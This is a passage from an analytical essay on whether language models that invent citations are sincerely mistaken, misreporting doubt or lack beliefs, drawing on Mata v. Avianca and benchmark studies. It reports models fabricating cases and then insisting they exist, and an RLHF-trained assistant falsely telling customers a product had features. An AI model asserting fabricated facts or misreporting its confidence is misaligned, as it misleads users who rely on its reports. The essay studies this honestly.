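| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

(The shares of wrong answers come from subtracting the published scores, so they may be off by a point.)

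All four models declined more often as the stated stakes rose, and all four scored better at a 1-point penalty when they knew about it. The second result is more informative, because declining more questions at random would have moved a model's score toward zero. The models must have declined mostly questions they would have got wrong, or else improved their answers. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the plain questions, and when told always to guess, it got another 9% of the whole set right. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on about 27% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 55% of those it had answered. So it has some usable information about when it is likely to be wrong.

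This is the strongest support here for the weak form, but the models were answering short factual questions, not requests for references. All four are reasoning models, so the warning about penalties may also have made them check their answers more carefully. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question. At the 3-point penalty, fewer than 75% of the answers they chose to give were right. A model that knew its chances of being right and acted on them would not score below zero. The scores don't show whether these models overestimated their chances or estimated them correctly and answered anyway, and only the latter is misreporting.

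The consistency check removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers and only about a seventh of its right ones, so comparing repeated answers helps identify which ones to doubt. But a model writing a single reference has only one answer and nothing to compare it with. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* takes incompatible answers to the same question to indicate that the model has no stable underlying belief. On that reading, the model that gave the three birthdays wasn't concealing anything, because it had no settled view. Inconsistency is good evidence against a sincere belief in any one answer, but it doesn't show whether the model is hiding a doubt or has no opinion.

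### Conscious avoidance

American courts have had to describe people whose state of mind falls between honest error and knowing falsehood. The clearest recent case about invented citations is *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark dispute in the Southern District of New York. On 5 February 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla decided the case against one of the defendants because of what its lawyer had filed. In the lawyer's first brief, 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. When Failla said at a hearing that one-quarter of the cases were fake, he corrected her with the exact figures. She accepted the correction but wrote that it was still 14 fake cases too many.

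The lawyer said he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review and had not fully checked the citations himself. He could have used the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis at a bar association library but said he hadn't had time. After the court warned him, he filed a response with a false quotation and then a draft reply that cited another nonexistent case.

To impose these sanctions, Failla had to find subjective bad faith; an honest mistake would not have been enough. She found that the lawyer "knew, or consciously avoided learning" that the cases did not provide valid legal support. Conscious avoidance means being aware that something is highly probable and deliberately not confirming it. The National Law Review (2026) stresses that the court therefore did not have to find that the lawyer knew the citations were fake. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* had also relied on conscious avoidance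 in 2023, along with the lawyers' false and misleading statements to the court.

These findings are about lawyers, and Failla made no finding about what any AI system believed. Her opinion does not establish which of the tools the lawyer mentioned had produced the 14 cases. The category is still useful for the weak form because the lawyer's doubt was about the process. Failla found that he knew, or was aware of a high probability, that using AI as he did would generate faulty citations, not that he doubted each case in turn. A recent model has very likely trained on many articles about chatbots inventing references, so it may have information that counts against any obscure reference it writes from memory, even when nothing about the title looks wrong.

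The comparison doesn't hold for avoidance, because the lawyer had a way to find out and chose not to use it. A model without a search tool can't look the case up, so it has nothing to avoid, although a model that has a search tool and doesn't use it comes closer. Failla also lists claiming knowledge while knowing that one lacks it as a kind of bad faith. This fits the weak form better because it requires no opportunity to check, but the speaker must still know that they lack the knowledge, and whether a model knows this is the point in dispute.

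### What the view predicts

If the strong form is right, a model questioned in a new session should deny that its invented articles exist more often than it denies that equally obscure real ones do. If only the weak form is right, the model might give an invented article a middling probability, name different authors each time it is asked, which is the kind of sign Agrawal and colleagues looked for in 2024, or express equal doubt about real and invented articles. An AUC of 0.5 would count heavily against the strong form, but would be consistent with the weak form if the model's stated confidence in both groups were low.

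Stating a penalty for errors should reduce the number of fabricated citations, mainly by making the model decline more often, while most of its real references survive. Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioural calibration" for the ideal case, in which the model respects every stated confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, for example, at least three-quarters of the references it still offers should be real. Passing this test on references would show that the model had usable information about its own reliability. If it resumed giving the doubtful references without comment once the penalty was removed, that would be good evidence of misreporting, especially if it had not needed to think for longer to identify them as doubtful.

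A probe of a model's internal states that detects an invented title after the model has finished writing it may only be picking up a signal that arose when the model processed the finished title. The misreporting view requires a signal of doubt to be present before or during the writing. The signal must also affect what the model says, so that strengthening it makes the model decline or hedge and weakening it makes the model more likely to invent a citation. A signal without this effect would show that the model contains the information, but not that the information was available for it to report.

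## The view that there is no belief to be sincere about

A model may neither believe nor doubt that the work it cites exists, though the sincere-mistake view and the misreporting view both assume that it does one or the other. A random-name generator has no beliefs about whether the people it names exist. If a model writes references in a similar way, the question of whether it was sincere or lying doesn't apply.

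Philosophers have argued that a model has no belief to be sincere about because it is indifferent to truth, because it is playing a character, or because it may not have beliefs at all. These arguments are independent. For example, a model could be indifferent to truth and still have beliefs, as many human bullshitters do.

### Indifference to truth

In his essay "On Bullshit" (1986), Harry Frankfurt argues that a liar has to keep track of what he thinks is true in order to hide it, while a bullshitter pays no attention to the truth. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he adds that a bullshitter need not deceive us about the facts or his beliefs, but does try to deceive us about what he is up to. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful. The politician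 doesn't know whether this is true, and doesn't care as long as the audience thinks he is sincere.

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied the idea to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it hard if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and soft if not. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has no intentions, it doesn't intend to say anything true. Any intentions it does have come from its design, and its developers designed it to write convincing text, so truth matters only when it helps the text to convince.

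Suppose a lawyer asks a model for decisions on an airline's liability for an injured passenger, and it supplies a case that no court decided. The citation is soft bullshit if the model wrote the parties' names, the court and the year because they suited the request, and nothing in the process depended on whether the case exists. A full citation gives the impression that someone has looked the case up, and it is hard bullshit only if the model also intended to create that impression or a similar one. Hicks and colleagues think ChatGPT may be a hard bullshitter, because its function is to imitate a human speaker and a function can resemble an intention. They admit that this depends on controversial views about the mind.

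They also conclude that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it is right, because it produces true and false statements in the same way. The sincere-mistake view starts from the same premise but concludes that both kinds of statement express beliefs, so the premise can't settle which view is correct. The relevant question is whether the process that produces the statements depends in any way on which works exist.

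Fisher thinks the comparison with human bullshitting is broadly right, but objects that something without mental states may not be a speaker at all. Wind in the trees can make a "shhh" sound without telling anyone to be quiet, so it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says. She therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" without mentioning mental states, as answering a factual question without having assessed whether the answer is true. On this definition, a model that freely generates a reference is bullshitting, but one that first checks the reference against a database is not, even if the database is wrong.

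In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT wrote a detailed account set in the summer of 1992. In November, it answered the same prompt by saying that no such incident was documented. It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, though she notes that other users could still get false accounts. A model might also reject the story without looking anything up, because nothing in its training supports the story. If that counts as assessing the story for truth, a model without a search tool can also stop bullshitting, and whether it bullshits about references depends on what happens inside it.

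A more direct reply to the indifference argument is that a system may need to track the truth to achieve some other goal (Levinstein and Herrmann 2023, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*). *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) compares this with evolution, which favoured reproduction but still produced people who track the truth in some areas. A model trained to predict text might likewise come to track which cases exist, because real briefs mostly cite real cases. Training for accuracy should strengthen this tendency. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested on short factual questions scored better when told the penalty for errors, which would be hard to explain if nothing in them were sensitive to truth.

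*The Polite Liar* (2025) attributes the indifference to the training instead. By its definition, any process that generates assertions and is rewarded for seeming convincing, regardless of accuracy, produces "bullshit without bullshitter". The definition fits training in which human raters reward a reference that looks right because they can't or don't check it, but not right-or-wrong exam scoring, which rewards only correct answers even though it encourages bluffing.

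Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, proposed a way to measure indifference. Their Bullshit Index is

Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between a model's confidence that a statement is true and whether it claims that the statement is true. They estimate the confidence by asking the model a multiple-choice question and reading the probability of the first token of its answer.

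Suppose a model is 90% confident that each of two works exists and 10% confident that each of two others does. If it affirms the likely works and denies the unlikely ones, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it denies the likely works and affirms the unlikely ones, r is −1, but the index is still 0 because a systematic liar's claims also depend on its beliefs. If it affirms one likely and one unlikely work and denies the other two, r is 0 and the index is 1.

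Liang and colleagues used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. In simulated shopping conversations, an assistant told customers whether the cheapest product had a feature they wanted. When an assistant built on Meta's Llama-3-8b had no information about the feature, it claimed the product had it in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed the feature was missing, the rate of such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The index rose by 0.285.

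An assistant with no information about a feature is in roughly the same position as a model asked for a source it can't recall. But Liang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had mainly made the model uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. This looks more like misreporting a belief than lacking one. The models were small and were rewarded for immediate customer satisfaction, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for citations.

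To use the index on references, researchers would need to ask about some works that the model labels as nonexistent. If a model only cites works as real, its output contains no denials to compare with its claims, so r is undefined.

Whether bullshit rules out belief depends on the definition. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) describes a formal definition of bullshit under which the speaker believes neither the statement nor its negation, and notes that Frankfurt's account doesn't specifically include this condition. The no-belief view depends on the formal definition, but the indifference argument supports only Frankfurt's.

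### Playing a character

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. On this account, a model asked for precedents names a case because it is continuing the conversation as a knowledgeable lawyer would.

Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start and answers questions about it. A chatbot that claims to be thinking of an object may not have picked one. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier answers. Similarly, when a model writes "the leading case is", there may be nothing inside it that determines which case it will name.

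If the model is playing a character, it is unclear whose belief would make the citation sincere. The character is one candidate, since a lawyer who cites a case normally believes it exists. But a fictional character has only the beliefs written into the text, which may not yet establish whether this lawyer is mistaken or bluffing. If the user asks "are you sure?", the model may apologise for an honest mix-up or admit to making the case up. Either reply would fit the earlier text, so neither is much evidence of the model's state when it wrote the citation.

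The belief might instead belong to the model, much as an actor has beliefs apart from the character's. An actor who speaks a false line isn't lying, because the audience knows it is watching a play, but a lawyer asking for precedents hasn't agreed to watch one. If the model itself believes the case is invented, the comparison with acting gives us no reason to ignore that belief. Role-play therefore supports the no-belief view only if there is no actor behind the character, which needs separate evidence.

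The best reply is that playing an expert without a script takes expertise, and a model that gives many correct references from memory has some. Developers also train a chatbot to play much the same assistant in most conversations. If the same expertise guides that assistant everywhere, it makes little practical difference whether we attribute it to the model or the character. Fisher notes that Shanahan and colleagues separate "dialogue agents" from the models underneath, but she sets the distinction aside for her purposes.

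The distinction between a model and the character it plays matters more if changing the character changes the answer. Suppose a model says an invented case is real when it plays a confident barrister, but says it isn't when it plays a careful librarian. We can't just pick one answer as its real belief. Telling it to drop the act doesn't solve the problem, because that instruction is also part of the prompt. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, a model can base its answer on anything in the prompt, so clever questions alone can't reveal what it "really thinks". If the model denied that the case was real in every role, we would have better reason to think the denial reflects more than the role.

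### What a state must do to count as a belief

Some sceptics argue that models can't have beliefs because they only predict sequences of words (the "stochastic parrots" challenge). Another objection is that models rely on memorisation and shallow shortcuts. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that neither objection succeeds. The memorisation objection is especially weak for references. A lawyer can't infer from a general rule that a particular case exists, so a lawyer who knows this without checking has also memorised it.

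Herrmann and Levinstein ask whether a model has an internal state that marks statements as true or false, or more or less likely, and that helps determine what it writes. They don't claim that models have beliefs. They set four conditions for such a state to count as belief-like, which a state can meet to varying degrees. They think that if no state meets these conditions, it would probably not be helpful to say that the model has beliefs. The conditions can be applied to the statement "this case exists".

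**Accuracy.** The state should usually be right about cases we expect the model to know, such as Brown v. Board of Education. It can be wrong about others, so a model could falsely believe that an invented case exists. But most cases we can be sure a model knows are famous, so a state that tracked fame rather than whether a case exists would pass the same test. Herrmann and Levinstein raise this problem for truth in general, which often coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Researchers could test for it with obscure real cases and with famous cases that never happened, such as Jarndyce v Jarndyce, from Dickens's *Bleak House*, and Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, which ChatGPT invented and the lawyers in Mata v. Avianca cited.

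To meet the **coherence** condition, the state should treat "this case exists" and "a court decided this case" alike, and "there is no such case" as the opposite. It should also be consistent for combinations, such as the claim that two cases both exist. A chatbot would fail this condition if its internal state marked all three of the titles it gave for Kalai's dissertation as correct.

**Uniformity** means that the same state should work across subjects, so researchers can use what they learn about court decisions to read the model's beliefs about journal articles. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this as a pragmatic condition. A model that tracked the two in completely different ways would still have beliefs in some sense, but not a single belief-like representation.

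For an internal state to count as a belief, the model should use it when deciding what to write. If researchers altered the state so that a real case registered as nonexistent, the model might stop recommending the case or start warning users about it. This is hard to test because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goals. A model that registered a case as invented would leave it out if it aimed to be honest but might cite it if it aimed to deceive, so a fabricated citation doesn't show that the model ignored the state.

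In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) find no consensus on whether models have beliefs. They also argue that the four conditions don't distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept something is to act as if it were true, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer, for example, may accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial. Like beliefs, acceptances guide what a speaker says, can cover many subjects and have to be fairly consistent, so a state could meet all four conditions and still not be a belief.

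Friedman and Duede say that beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to another, while acceptances vary with the practical stakes. A model might accept that a case exists because it is writing a brief that needs one. To test this, researchers could ask a model about the same case during a practice exercise and during work on a real filing, with the same evidence each time. If the model's internal verdict on whether the case exists changed with the stakes alone, that would suggest acceptance. However, Friedman and Duede also mention theories on which a person's beliefs are fragmented, so that different contexts bring out different ones. On those theories, a change of verdict would not rule out belief.

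The no-belief view can apply to invented citations even if models have some beliefs. A model could have something close to a belief that Brown v. Board of Education exists, but no belief about whether a case it has just composed exists. Similarly, most people have no belief about whether a given obscure case exists. This narrower claim is more plausible than the claim that models have no beliefs at all, and if true, it is enough to make a particular fabricated citation neither sincere nor a lie. It doesn't rule out the weak form of misreporting, which requires no belief about any particular case.

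### Who asserts that the case exists

A statement can be a sincere assertion only if someone asserts it, and in a court filing the lawyer does. A lawyer who signs a brief in an American federal court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge and belief after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a proper basis in law. The model's contribution is more like a ghostwriter's draft, and the lawyer can be sincere about the citation whatever the model's internal state was.

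In a chat, nobody has adopted the model's words yet. Philosophers usually hold that saying something requires the right kind of intentions, and on some accounts asserting it also means taking responsibility for it. A court can't usefully fine a model for inventing a case, as it can a lawyer for citing one. Fisher avoids the dispute over whether models assert anything by saying that they issue "propositional contents in response to fact-seeking prompts". On her account, a citation can be true or false in the relevant sense if the prompt asked for precedents, but not if it asked for a courtroom scene in a novel.

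According to Liang and colleagues, Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu define bullshit from language models by the intent of the systems' designers and deny that AI has beliefs in any meaningful sense. Liang and colleagues instead treat a model as an agent with an "effective intent" (the outcomes it prioritises) and an "effective belief" (how it represents reality internally).

If a model's words aren't assertions, its fabricated citations are, strictly speaking, neither sincere nor insincere. But we can still ask whether the model had information that a citation was invented, and whether that information affected what it wrote. A user needs those answers to decide how far to trust a citation.

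### What would count against the view

Hicks and colleagues say that ChatGPT can't care about the truth because it can't care about anything. No experiment could count against this, because even if a model confirmed every real case and rejected every invented one, someone could still say that it didn't care which cases were real. A testable version of the view is that, when a model writes a fabricated citation, it has no belief-like state about whether the work exists.

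It would count against this version if a model's verdict on an invented reference stayed the same when researchers changed the wording, the character or the stakes, but changed when the model saw relevant evidence, such as a failed database search. The case against it would be stronger if researchers also found an internal state that met Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and showed that altering it changed what the model cited. Whether that state marked the invented work as real or doubtful would then help decide between the other two views.

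The no-belief view would gain support if a model's verdicts on its invented citations shifted with the wording of the question or the role it was given, while its verdicts on real works it knew well were steadier. Failing to find an internal state that would count as belief would be weaker evidence, because the tools for finding one are still unreliable. Cooney (2026) tested four kinds of lie detector in *Did you lie?* and concluded that current ones can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

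## What questioning the model reveals

One way to find out whether a model treats an invented case as real is to ask it, as the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz did in 2023 in *Mata v. Avianca*. The airline had argued that his client, Roberto Mata, sued too late. Schwartz's firm had limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine", according to Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

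Schwartz told ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. ChatGPT replied that a bankruptcy filing does pause it, but cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and "more cases", and ChatGPT made them up. One was Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, supposedly a 2019 decision of a federal appeals court. When Schwartz later asked whether Varghese was a real case and whether the others were fake, ChatGPT answered that Varghese "does indeed exist" and that its cases were on Westlaw and LexisNexis.

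Schwartz gave the court two accounts of this exchange. In May he said he had trusted the cases because of ChatGPT's assurances. In June he said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that Varghese was fake. He said the reply confirmed that ChatGPT was answering "without regard for the truth". Castel treated the shifting explanations as evidence of bad faith. Schwartz's second account comes close to Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, but ChatGPT's "yes" doesn't support that reading over the others, because a liar or someone who sincerely believed Varghese was real would also have said yes.

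When the court ordered the lawyers to produce the Varghese decision, they filed an excerpt that ChatGPT had written. It starts with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then describes the claims of Anish Varghese, who couldn't board an overbooked flight to New York. His bankruptcy is first under Chapter 7 of the bankruptcy code and later under Chapter 13. The docket number and the page in the law reports belong to other cases. Someone recalling a real decision would be unlikely to change the plaintiff halfway through, so asking for details may reveal more than asking whether a case exists.

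### Why the same conversation is a poor place to ask

Schwartz seems to have asked about Varghese in the same conversation that produced it, since he referred to "the other cases you provided". ChatGPT's reply therefore depended on that conversation, which already contained a full citation and a description of the ruling. People who describe a court decision in detail rarely go on to say that it doesn't exist, so "yes" was a likely continuation, even if ChatGPT might have answered differently when given only the name.

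Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, measured how strongly earlier text can bind a model. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, which asked:

- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime (it always was);
- whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college (none had);
- whether a list of 12 flights contained a route between two cities (it never did).

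They chose questions that a model can't reliably answer in a single step. Both models nevertheless began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, and then had to justify that answer. ChatGPT got about 40% of the questions right and GPT-4 about 17%. GPT-4 said, for example, that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. (That product is 9,685.)

Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model about the false claim from each wrong explanation in a new session. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as incorrect, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. For example, GPT-4 no longer said that 13 divides 9,677. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern hallucination snowballing: a model gives a wrong answer, then supports it with statements that it can recognise as false when asked about them separately.

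Telling the models to reason step by step before answering removed all the errors about senators and most of the other errors. But about 95% of the remaining wrong answers included a claim that the model could identify as false.

This shows that a model's claim in one context can conflict with its answer in another, though the recognition rates may overstate how well models recognise their errors. Every claim in the second stage was false, so a model that tended to say no would have scored well without recognising anything. The tasks also differ from checking citations, because a model can check a factor by arithmetic and a flight by rereading the list, but it can't use either method to check whether a court decided Varghese.

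The pattern resembles what happened to Schwartz. ChatGPT's first answer was that bankruptcy pauses the time limit, and he then asked for cases to support it. The invented cases may have been snowballed errors, produced to fit a legal conclusion already in the conversation. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to a false premise or repeated wrong answers in the text, which strengthen the model's association with the false output. If that is right, each request for more cases would have made further inventions more likely.

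Larger models don't necessarily resist this better. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) examined long factual answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and measured how much more often unsupported claims followed other unsupported claims than they followed supported ones. The ratio rose from 1.28 in the smallest model to 2.85 in the largest. It rose from 1.08 to 1.71 in answers that contained both kinds of claim, which suggests that the model knew something about the topic. Some of this may reflect gaps in the models' knowledge, because neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure detail. All these models are also small by 2026 standards.

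### Asking about invented titles in new sessions

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested whether models could, in new sessions, identify references they had invented. They asked each model for the titles of 1,000 existing references, five on each of 200 topics drawn at random from a standard classification of computer science. They labelled a title invented if a web search for the exact title found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with at least 99 of the labels.

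By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6%, and Meta's Llama 2 70B 66.2%. GPT-3 and two smaller Llama 2 models invented between 68% and 77%. These 2023 models had to supply five titles whether or not they could recall that many, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current models invent references.

Agrawal and colleagues then used direct queries to ask each model whether the titles it had generated belonged to real works. They used three versions: a plain question, one that mentioned that a language model had generated the reference, and one that also included other references for comparison. They asked each version ten times and used the share of "yes" answers as the score.

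An indirect query asks about a detail of the work. Researchers asked each model, in three separate sessions, to name the work's authors. The same model then compared the lists in pairs and estimated how much they overlapped. The average overlap was the title's score, from 0 for no names in common to 1 for complete agreement. The method assumes that a model's answers vary more when it guesses than when it recalls.

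The AUC measures how well each score separated real titles from invented ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4, the indirect query had an AUC of 0.878, and the best direct query, the plain question, had 0.887. The indirect query did better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B. Averaging the direct and indirect scores gave the best result for every model, but neither kind of query worked well for the small Llama models.

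These are good results for a method that uses nothing outside the model. But an AUC measures only how well the method ranks real works above invented ones. Suppose a model answers that a work exists ten times out of ten when the work is real and nine times out of ten when it is invented. Its AUC is a perfect 1, even though it almost always confirms its inventions. GPT-4's 0.887 therefore shows that it tended to confirm invented titles less often than real ones, not that it usually denied them.

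### Two invented titles

One of the paper's examples is the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". When asked directly, the model said that it exists, so that question alone would have passed it as real. When asked who wrote it, the model named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one answer, Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another, and Mark Braverman and three others in a third. No name appears twice, so every pair of lists has an overlap of 0, and the title's overall overlap is also 0.

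The disagreement is still not entirely random. Rao and Yehudayoff wrote a textbook called *Communication Complexity and Applications*, so the model seems to have based one of its three answers on a memory of a real book with nearly the same title.

In the other example, GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making". In all three sessions it named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*, so the indirect query classified the invented title as real. In two of three sessions, GPT-4 also attributed an invented title that began "Exploratory Data Analysis" to John Tukey, who wrote the classic book of that name.

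The Hillier and Lieberman title may be better described as a corrupted citation than a fabricated one. GPT-4 wrote the title of a real book up to the word "Research", and made it a different title only by adding more words. If it was referring to this book, it got the authors right and the title wrong, a mistake that the sincere-mistake view explains best. The search for exact titles would count this as an invention, just as it would a title that resembles no real work.

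Agrawal and colleagues also list the indirect scores of 30 invented and 30 real titles, chosen at random, from both GPT-4 and ChatGPT, so readers can count how often each kind of result occurred.

| Titles (30 in each row) | Score of 0 | Between 0 and 1 | Score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, invented | 26 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4, real | 2 | 9 | 19 |
| ChatGPT, invented | 23 | 6 | 1 |
| ChatGPT, real | 8 | 11 | 11 |

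Consistent answers about invented titles were rare, but eight of ChatGPT's 30 real titles also scored 0 for consistency, including *Handbook of Imaging Materials* and *Advanced Logic Synthesis*. Many of the real titles that scored 1 are standard textbooks, such as *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, so the score may partly measure how famous a work is. The experiment did not compare invented titles with equally obscure real ones, which would settle this.

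Models sometimes replied that they could not find the reference instead of listing authors, and Agrawal and colleagues also scored this as 0, meaning no overlap. Such a reply expresses some doubt about the work, unlike confidently naming three different sets of authors. The published scores combine these two responses, although only the first is direct evidence that the model recognised a problem.

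### Asking whether a court case exists

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 5,000 real cases from each of three levels of the American federal courts. In one task, the models had to say, yes or no, whether a case was real. A model that always said yes would get a perfect score on real cases, so the researchers repeated the question with cases they had made up, such as "SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong, 656 F.3d 262". The table shows how often each model said yes when given no examples of correct answers.

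| Model | Supreme Court: real / made up | Appeals courts: real / made up | District courts: real / made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% / 0% | 76% / 3% | 83% / 7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% / 66% | 100% / 80% | 100% / 97% |
| PaLM 2 | 95% / 17% | 98% / 67% | 98% / 71% |
| Llama 2 | 70% / 0% | 84% / 0% | 76% / 0% |

A "yes" from GPT-3.5 was very weak evidence that a case existed. If a lawyer thinks there is a 50% chance that an appeals-court case exists, a yes from GPT-3.5 should raise this only to about 56%, while a yes from GPT-4 should raise it to about 96%. The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 when Schwartz was using it. If that was his version, it would probably have answered that Varghese was real in a new session too.

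This bias may also explain why indirect queries worked better than direct ones for ChatGPT in the experiment with computer-science titles. If a model answers yes to nearly every direct query, its answers reveal little about which titles are real, but it still has to produce names when asked for authors.

Dahl and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and Llama 2 had the opposite bias, toward denying that any case exists. Their figures for the plain question don't support this. Both models confirmed 70–84% of real cases and rejected almost all the made-up ones, which a model with a general bias toward "no" would not have done.

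But they may have done so without remembering the cases. People made up these fake cases, and a company called SolarFlare Technologies may not sound like a typical party to a federal appeal. A model would probably rate the cases it invents as more plausible, because it generates names that are likely. Memory also doesn't easily explain how GPT-4's answers varied by court. When the prompt included three worked examples, GPT-4 confirmed 95% of real district-court cases but only 82% of real Supreme Court cases, even though Supreme Court decisions are generally better known and the models made fewer errors about them across the other tasks. One possible reason is that the Supreme Court sample goes back to 1794, so it includes old cases whose names may look unusual.

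Llama 2's answers depended even more on the prompt. It confirmed most real cases when the prompt had no examples, but denied almost all of them when the prompt had three. The last example was a nonexistent case with the answer "no", so Llama 2 may have repeated that answer. Whatever the cause, an answer that reverses when someone adds a few examples is unlikely to reflect a belief. This supports the no-belief view for Llama 2 and obscure cases, but GPT-4's answers were much steadier.

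### Questions that assume the answer

A false assumption in a question can also affect the answer. Dahl and colleagues asked the models what a judge had argued in a dissent, using real cases in which that judge had not dissented. They also asked what year the Supreme Court had overruled a decision that it had never overruled.

GPT-4 accepted the false premise that a judge had dissented in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals-court cases. The rates were 34% and 41% for GPT-3.5, and 99% and 98% for PaLM 2. Llama 2 almost never accepted the premise, but its answers often rejected it by wrongly stating that the case or the judge did not exist.

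On the question about overruled decisions, GPT-4 gave false answers in 53% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 82% and PaLM 2 in all of them. But the prompt told the models to give only the year, which left no room to reject the false premise. The dissent question had no such restriction, so it better measures how often models accept a false premise.

In both tests, a model could give the requested detail without having any view about whether the premise was true. The indirect query has the same weakness, because asking who wrote a paper assumes that someone did. When GPT-4 supplies authors for an invented title, it may be going along with the question rather than reaffirming that the work exists. Schwartz's request for "specific holdings" also assumed that there were holdings to find.

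### Whether inconsistent answers show that the model knows

Models name authors consistently for real works but inconsistently for invented ones. Agrawal and colleagues conclude from this that a model "can be said to 'know'" when it is inventing references. They put "know" in quotation marks and limit the claim to this sense, but readers can still easily read too much into it.

Suppose you ask a friend on three different days who wrote an obscure novel, and she gives three different names. You can conclude that she doesn't remember the author and, if she gave each name without hesitation, that she was overconfident. But her inconsistency isn't evidence of whether she believes the novel exists, because she could have seen it on a shelf and forgotten who wrote it.

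Real court cases show the same gap between knowing that a work exists and knowing its details. With three examples in the prompt, GPT-4 confirmed that 95% of the real district-court cases exist, but it named the right court for only 17% and the right judge for 8%. A test that treated missing details as a sign of invention would reject most of these real cases. It would also penalise a model that recognises a real paper but invents some of its co-authors.

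The indirect method also relies on an inference that the model never makes. The model answers one question about authors in each session and has no access to the other sessions. When it compares two lists of authors, the prompt doesn't mention the title or ask whether the work exists. The researchers supply the rule that disagreement means invention. They took the idea from police interviews, in which detectives question people separately and look for conflicts between their accounts. A conflict may show the detective that a story is false even if none of the witnesses knew it was.

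Consistent answers don't prove that a model remembers a fact, either. Dahl and colleagues measured a model's confidence by asking a question ten more times and counting how often it repeated its main answer. When they asked GPT-4 who had written real Supreme Court opinions, its main answer was right about 20% of the time. Their figures imply that it gave that answer again about 64% of the time, so it must often have repeated the same wrong name. The models tended to favour certain judges, such as Joseph Story for Llama 2. Guesses about who wrote a paper vary more because thousands of people could have written it, while only a few justices could have written a given opinion.

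For this reason, Dahl and colleagues used only contradictions as evidence in their harder tasks, such as stating what a case decided. At least one of two contradictory answers must be false, but answers that agree may both be false too, so the method gives a minimum error rate. Like the indirect query, it can show that a model is wrong without showing that the model recognized the error.

The three groups of authors given for the communication-complexity survey count against a stable belief about who wrote it, just as the three titles for Kalai's dissertation count against a stable belief about its title. The model may also have had grounds for doubt within a single session. If its guesses vary across sessions, its probabilities are probably spread over many candidate names each time instead of concentrated on one. That is information about uncertainty, which the weak form of the misreporting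 view requires. But it concerns the author, and nothing in these experiments shows that the model can use it to judge whether the work exists.

The direct queries are better evidence about existence because the model gives the verdict itself. They also address whether the false references models write are mostly the few they can't recognise as false, which Guo and Li's work on limited memory left open. GPT-4's AUC of 0.887 suggests that this wasn't true of it in 2023. In new sessions, it tended to rate its invented titles below the real ones it had produced. That is hard to reconcile with it sincerely believing in all the titles equally, unless the difference comes entirely from the fame of the real ones.

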